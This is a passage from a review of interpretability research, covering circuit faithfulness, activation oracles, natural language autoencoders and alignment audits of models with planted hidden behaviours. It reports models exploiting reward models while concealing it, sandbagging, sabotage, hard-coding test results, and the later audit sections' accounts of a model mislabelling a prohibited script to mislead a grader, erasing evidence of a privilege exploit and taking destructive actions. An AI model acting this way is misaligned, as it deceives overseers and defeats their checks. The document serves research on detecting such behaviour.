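The search for small circuits has a serious weakness, because it can find an accurate circuit even for a nonsense task. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) shows this with small models trained on stories. The real task was to continue sentences such as "when leo ran to the beach" with "he" or "she". In the nonsense version, the correct continuation was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The search still found a circuit that was right more than 95% of the time. That circuit needed about 30 nodes, compared with about 10 for the real task, so circuit size does provide some information.

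The search fails this test, which resembles training an image network on shuffled labels. Nothing in training would have led the model to learn the nonsense rule, so the search must have created the behaviour by choosing which parts to disable. Earlier studies had similarly found that selecting parts of a network with random weights can give good results on image tasks. The first failure of heatmaps can therefore recur when researchers optimise a circuit for its score.

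Circuits for real tasks could mislead too. In sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged", the pronoun that follows should match the gender of the first person named. During the search, the two people always had opposite genders, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the opposite of the second person's gender. Many of the circuits did this and failed when both people had the same gender, although the full model was right for 81% of such sentences.

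Drori disabled nodes by setting them to zero, which usually gave smaller circuits than setting them to their average values. Drori acknowledges that using averages might have given more faithful circuits. The criticism applies to the search, not to sparse training. Gao and colleagues also acknowledge that their ablation is an imperfect measure of faithfulness.

### Descriptions of individual weights

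*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, July 2026) tested sparse models without choosing a task or searching for a circuit. The researchers deleted one weight at a time and recorded which predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short rule for when each weight matters, such as when the current word is "import" or "from".

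To test a rule, they deleted the weight everywhere except where the rule applied. The rule passed if keeping the weight only there recovered at least 75% of its effect, and keeping it only where the rule did not apply recovered at most 25%. A rule also had to apply to no more than half of the text, since one that always applied would recover the whole effect. The table gives the share of nonzero weights with a rule that passed. The last column counts only weights whose rules passed reliably across ten new samples of text.

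| Model | Text used to write the rule | New text | Reliable on new text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Ordinary, stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Ordinary, mixed text (Pythia) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

Among weights with a large effect on the model's predictions, 20% to 30% had successful rules in the sparse models, compared with 0% to 3% in the ordinary ones. The figure for ordinary models is based on very little data, because they have hardly any weights with such a large effect, and the Pythia sample had none. The last column of the table is a fairer comparison, and the sparse models still do much better there. The first column would be misleading alone, because nearly all of Pythia's apparent successes disappeared on further testing.

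Such a rule predicts when a weight matters but not what it computes. The percentages also vary by up to about 30 points depending on which language model writes the rules, although the order of the four models stayed the same.

The main obstacle is the computing power needed to train and run sparse models, which Gao and colleagues estimate at 100 to 1,000 times that of ordinary models with similar ability. They expect that sparse models will probably never match the most capable systems. As an alternative, they trained a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one, with connections that translate activations between the two. In a test with a four-layer model, they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the ordinary model, which became much more likely to close double-quoted text with a single quotation mark. A similar edit on a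 second task had a weaker effect.

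## Audits of language models with a hidden behaviour planted in them

Adebayo and colleagues planted a hospital tag in X-rays to test whether heatmaps would reveal a shortcut nobody suspected. Researchers now run similar experiments, called auditing games, on language models. One group trains a hidden behaviour into a model, and investigators try to find it without being told what it is. Interpretability tools have helped in some of these games, but in the largest comparison, better ways of prompting the model helped more. Anthropic also uses interpretability to audit its own models before release, and in one case this helped trace an unexpected fault to its cause.

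### A model that exploits its grader

In 2025, Samuel Marks and other researchers trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to pursue a hidden objective. The objective was to exploit errors in reward models, which companies use to score a language model's answers during training. This meant giving whatever answers would score highly, even if they were worse for the user. Four teams looked for the objective, and three found it.

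*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), which reused this model, describes how it was trained. The model first learned from text that included documents about a fictitious Oxford study, which listed 52 preferences supposedly shared by all reward models, such as liking chocolate in recipes or disliking advice to see a doctor. Further training then taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and conceal that it was doing so. An investigator who notices that the model favours chocolate in recipes has found only a symptom of the root cause, which is that the model is exploiting what it has learned about reward models.

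People can audit a given model this way only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* introduced an AI agent that could talk to the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. The agent found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts. It tended to stick to its early guesses, and combining the findings of many agents raised the success rate to 42%.

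Anthropic describes both interpretability and the data search as key to winning, but their contributions are hard to separate. The agents could succeed with a sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on the same data as the model, including the documents about the Oxford study, but failed with one trained on data that lacked those documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore suspect that an SAE may be largely a complicated way of searching the training data.

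### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

A single model can't show which tools work in general. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours in separate copies of Llama 3.3 70B, including flattering the user, making up citations about AI safety, and subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. They planted each behaviour by training on either example conversations or documents that described it. They also used a weaker and a stronger method of training the models not to admit the behaviour, which gave 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

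An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. In every investigation it could also hold ordinary conversations with the model, and at the end it made ten guesses at the hidden behaviour. An investigation counted as a success if any guess was right. This standard is generous because a real auditor would still have to work out which guess to believe.

| Tool added to ordinary conversation | Success rate |
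|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Completing raw text, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's side of a conversation, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Continuing an answer from a given opening, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques without a helper model | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Summaries of conversations held by another auditing program, Petri | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

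The helper model writes many different prompts, runs them all and returns the results to the agent. When the agent had to write its own prompts, the techniques were no better than ordinary conversation, so the improvement came from the variety of the helper's prompts.

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested five interpretability tools. Three were an SAE, an activation oracle that describes activations in words, and the logit lens, which turns a middle layer's activation into a prediction of the next token. The other two steered the model by adding a direction to its activations, and one of them was the honesty steering in the table.

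Interpretability helped most with models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against admitting it. On these models, the five interpretability tools averaged 46.9%, compared with 40.2% for conversation alone. One of the five, honesty steering, scored 11 points below conversation alone, so the other four must have averaged about 51%. But completing raw text with a helper model reached 86.6% on the same models. On models with the stronger training against admitting the behaviour, the interpretability tools lowered the agent's score by 3.5 to 3.8 points on average.

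But prompting isn't always enough. In a 2025 auditing game run by Jordan Taylor and other researchers, some models deliberately did badly on tests, and investigators limited to prompting could not identify them.

### Useful evidence that didn't help the investigator

Several tools in *AuditBench* produced relevant evidence that the agent failed to use. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. Clinicians in the Michigan trial had similar trouble acting on what the heatmaps showed.

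One planted behaviour was to cheat on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results. An SAE feature for the format of competitive programming problems was active, which was a good clue, but the agent responded with generic questions about puzzles and code and never tested for the cheating. It hardly used some of the other tools. In two-thirds of the investigations that offered raw text completion, the agent never used it.

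A tool can also distract the agent from something it would otherwise have found. The agent detected a model's strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 investigations when it used ordinary conversation, but in only 37 when it used Petri's summaries. The summaries did help it detect deference to users who are wrong, which it found in 41 of 64 investigations instead of 17. Steering models towards honesty often made them confess to faults they didn't have.

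The SAE did make a large difference in one case, where the hidden behaviour was scepticism towards AI regulation that appeared only when a conversation turned to specific laws. For one version of this model, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 attempts with conversation alone and 8 of 16 with the SAE, because the SAE's features for regulation and AI governance gave the agent a subject to ask about. The agent succeeded in 14 of 16 attempts with the activation oracle and 15 of 16 with each of two prompting tools.

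### Descriptions of activations in words

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) used the following steps.

1. Run the model under investigation on a prompt and save its activations at one layer.
2. Take a specially trained copy of the original model (the oracle) and give it a question, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?", with a placeholder token for each saved activation.
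3. After the oracle's second layer, add each saved activation v to the oracle's own activation h at the placeholder, scaled to the same length: h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v/‖v‖.
4. Let the oracle answer the question.

If h is (3, 4), its length is 5. A saved activation of (0, 10) is therefore scaled to (0, 5), and adding it to h gives h′ = (3, 9). Without scaling, a very long saved activation would make the oracle's own activation a negligible part of the sum.

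The oracle learned from about a million examples. Some were questions about instructions the model had received, some were yes-or-no questions about a text, and the rest required the oracle to predict the words before or after the activations. None of the activations came from a model with a planted secret.

Karvonen and colleagues then tested the oracles on models with hidden behaviours. Twenty of these models gave hints about a secret word without writing it. The oracles identified the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. On models that followed hidden instructions, the oracles scored 59% and the best earlier method scored 52%. Prompting did at least as well as the oracles on one of the three secret-keeping tasks.

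Even in the better results, many of the oracle's answers are wrong, and it gives them without warning because it wasn't trained to express uncertainty. The question can also suggest an answer, so an oracle asked for a secret word will name one whether or not the activation contains it. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) traces some of the weaknesses to the training examples and proposes using better conversations and activations from several layers.

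### Whether the prompt alone would do

A description of an activation is useful for interpretability only if it reveals more than the prompt does. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested whether two methods meet this standard, using questions such as which currency a country uses. Patchscopes inserts an activation into a model without extra training. Latent interpretation tuning (LIT) trains the describing model first, much as activation oracles do. As a baseline, the researchers gave the describing model only the original text. The table shows average accuracy over six kinds of question.

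| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Patchscopes, from activations | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| LIT, from activations | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Text only | 0.64 | 0.68 |

The activations gave no advantage. If a text mentions the United States and the describing model is asked about the currency, it only has to recover the country's name from the activation, because it can supply "dollar" from its own training. Its answer doesn't show that the other model was representing the currency.

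Li and colleagues trained the model being described on biographies of invented people, but did not train the describing model on them, so that the two models' knowledge would differ. LIT got a person's country right 72% of the time when the facts fitted the stereotypes suggested by people's names. Accuracy fell to 3% when the researchers shuffled the facts among the people, so the describing model had apparently been inferring countries from the names.

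They also tried the reverse, teaching the facts only to the describing model. This closely resembles the randomization test, because a faithful description should not contain facts that the examined model never learned. LIT still gave those facts 12% to 45% of the time, depending on the question. Guessing may explain many of these matches, because each question seems to have had at most ten possible answers. Still, the results show that the describing model will state facts that the examined model doesn't have.

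Karvonen and colleagues repeated the shuffled-facts test with their more broadly trained oracles. On three open models, training the oracles raised accuracy from about 5% to about 14%, and on Claude 3.5 Haiku accuracy reached 35%. The prompt contained only a name, so the oracles probably recovered some information from inside the model. But they missed most of it, since the open models could answer more than 80% of open-ended questions about these people when asked directly.

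### Explanations that have to rebuild the activation

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) are an alternative that doesn't need a question. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train two copies of a language model together. The verbalizer turns an activation x into a few short paragraphs, and the reconstructor uses only these paragraphs to compute an estimate x̂ of the activation. Training rewards text that makes the error ‖x − x̂‖² small. An SAE also rebuilds activations, but from a fixed dictionary of directions instead of free text.

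They measure success as

fraction of variance explained = 1 − (average error / variance of the activations)

A reconstruction that is always the average activation scores 0, and a perfect reconstruction scores 1. The NLAs in the study scored 0.6 to 0.8. In principle, the two copies could develop a private code, in which the text's meaning to them differs from its ordinary meaning. The researchers found little sign of this, because paraphrasing the text or translating it into French barely reduced the score.

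An explanation can contain false statements and still allow good reconstruction. For example, an NLA might produce the false statement that a text about a Korean dynasty names a particular king. This barely worsens the reconstruction, because the detail still points the reconstructor towards Korean history. Deleting true claims worsened the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to identify which individual claims were true. The researchers therefore rely on general themes, especially ones that recur at several tokens, rather than on details.

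*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) measured the same weakness in a controlled comparison. True descriptions of an activation beat descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons, but they beat fluent descriptions with one, two or four falsified claims only 56% to 64% of the time, where chance is 50%. The explanations depend strongly on the activation, so they avoid the first failure of heatmaps, but an investigator still can't assume their details are correct. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) adds that a claim can help reconstruction even if the model is insensitive to what the claim describes.

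Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reduced false claims in the explanations by using another language model to reward true ones near the end of training. Doing this throughout training made the explanations vague. Longer training improved reconstruction but made the explanations less useful for some purposes, such as identifying the steps of a mathematical solution.

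Bazzani and Mossing's comparison with plain text favoured NLAs more than Li and colleagues' did. They asked a small model, Qwen3-8B, to identify when a book was written, a writer's native language and a blogger's age group. Qwen did better from NLA explanations than from the text itself with almost every phrasing of the question, so the explanations brought out information that it could not report when asked. But Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, did far better than Qwen from the text alone, so a good enough reader could find the information there. Bazzani and Mossing also cite a 2026 study in which NLAs and several other methods were no better than reading the transcript at predicting whether an edited prompt would change a model's behaviour.

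### The hidden objective again

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used NLAs to replay the game with the fictitious Oxford study. They trained an NLA and an SAE on general text that did not include the invented documents, then gave an AI agent different combinations of tools.

Agents with an NLA could find the root cause without access to the training data. After an agent got the model to show a habit, such as adding chocolate to a recipe, the NLA's explanations sometimes described the habit as a known bias of reward models, and some named the Oxford study. The SAE did not reliably help. It had features for individual habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected them.

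When agents could search only the text that contained the invented documents, they did very well with search alone. They often searched for "reward model" and found the documents almost immediately, and the NLA mostly distracted them. Agents with access to all the training data did worse, because they mostly searched the later stages of training, where they expected to find the cause. NLAs helped in that case, though they did not significantly increase the number of individual habits that agents found.

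The result probably overstates somewhat how well NLAs work, because the researchers read activations from a layer where earlier work had already located a feature for reward-model bias. The output of NLAs trained on a later layer mentioned individual habits but not reward models. An auditor who doesn't know what is hidden can't choose the layer this way, and would have to train NLAs at several layers or hope to pick the right one.

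### Audits before release

In audits of real models, nobody knows the answer in advance, so a finding is most convincing when other evidence confirms it. The best example comes from the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, where early versions of the model sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The NLA explanations mentioned the language long before the answer began, and in one case before the user had written anything that might suggest Russian. This led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to suspect that the training data contained examples in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer. They searched the data and found some.

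The odd behaviour was already visible in this case, and interpretability helped explain it, as it did when Opus 4.6 ignored the result from a calculator tool that researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict, which could have looked like deliberate deception. NLA explanations and an attribution graph both indicated that it had worked out 491 before using the tool and then relied on its own answer.

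NLA explanations also described things the models had not written down. During training, Claude Mythos Preview used a macro that its instructions prohibited and labelled the script as macro-free. The explanations described the label as a way to mislead a grader, although the model's written output never mentioned one. Bazzani and Mossing report that NLAs also showed apparent reasoning about a grader in Claude Opus 4.8. An early version of Mythos Preview removed evidence of an exploit it had used to gain extra privileges, which the explanations described as an attempt to avoid detection.

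NLA explanations can reflect the describing model's guesses about a transcript, so these interpretations need confirmation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried to confirm an explanation in a simpler case. They asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number under a system prompt that rewarded even ones, and it usually gave an even number. They then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's explanation, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activation. This made the model give odd numbers more often than adding a random direction did. The result is good evidence that the explanation had captured something the model used, though the original behaviour was fragile and the researchers could not reproduce it through the public version of Claude.

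They also looked for signs that Opus 4.6 recognised tests as tests. They took 50 random tokens from each response and flagged the response if the explanation of even one referred to a test. In 10 of 16 evaluations, they flagged more than 5% of responses, and in seven of those 10 the model never mentioned being tested. As a control, they examined 50 ordinary coding conversations and flagged two, both of which were about designing tests.

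Because the researchers checked 50 tokens in each response, about 5% of responses would count as aware if one explanation in 1,000 mentioned a test by mistake. The control suggests that such mistakes are rare, but 50 conversations are too few to be sure. Measured awareness tended to fall when the tests were rewritten to look more realistic, as expected, but this would also happen if the NLA were inferring from the text that the conversation looked like a test. Measured awareness also rose when the researchers steered the model's activations towards the idea of being tested, and fell when they steered them away from it. That is better evidence that the NLA reads the activation, although it doesn't show what the model had represented before the researchers intervened.

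These audits now regularly use interpretability. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview has a section on the model's internals that analyses destructive actions, covering up wrongdoing and awareness of tests. In June 2026, Anthropic reported in the system card for Claude Mythos 5 that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal. Interpretability analyses indicated that the model was aware these actions were transgressive. Auditors would have difficulty distinguishing this from an innocent mistake by testing behaviour alone.

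Anthropic has also tested its whole auditing process on models with a known flaw. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) gave a human auditor, working with an AI agent, three models trained to sabotage the company and two harmless ones. The auditor identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither of the harmless models. Someone guessing by coin toss would get all five right one time in 32. But the researchers had not trained the saboteurs to hide, so the test does not show how well the process would work on a model that hides.

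### Planted faults and natural ones

Planted behaviours may be easier to find than those that arise by themselves. Sheshadri and colleagues cite research by Julian Minder and others, who found that training a model on one narrow subject changes a small part of its activations in ways that are easy to read. A fault that develops gradually over ordinary training might be more diffuse. Researchers can make planted behaviours less obvious by mixing ordinary conversations into the training data, but this can also weaken the behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues trained six models on half bad advice and half ordinary chat, and only one misbehaved more generally.

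The model in the Marks game was also unusual because it was trained on documents that described its own flaw, so an NLA could easily produce the words "reward model bias". The training data presumably contained no such description of the fault that made Opus 4.6 answer in Russian, and the researchers had to infer the cause from repeated references to a language. That success is a single case, but it is closer to the problem auditors face in practice.

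Planted behaviours may be harder to find than natural faults in one respect, because the *AuditBench* models had extra training not to admit what they were doing, whereas the Russian answers were in plain view. How much this matters depends on whether future models hide their faults, and how well. In *AuditBench*, the average success rate across tools was 51.3% for the easiest of the four kinds of model and 22.2% for the hardest. Nobody knows which kind a model with a natural fault would resemble.
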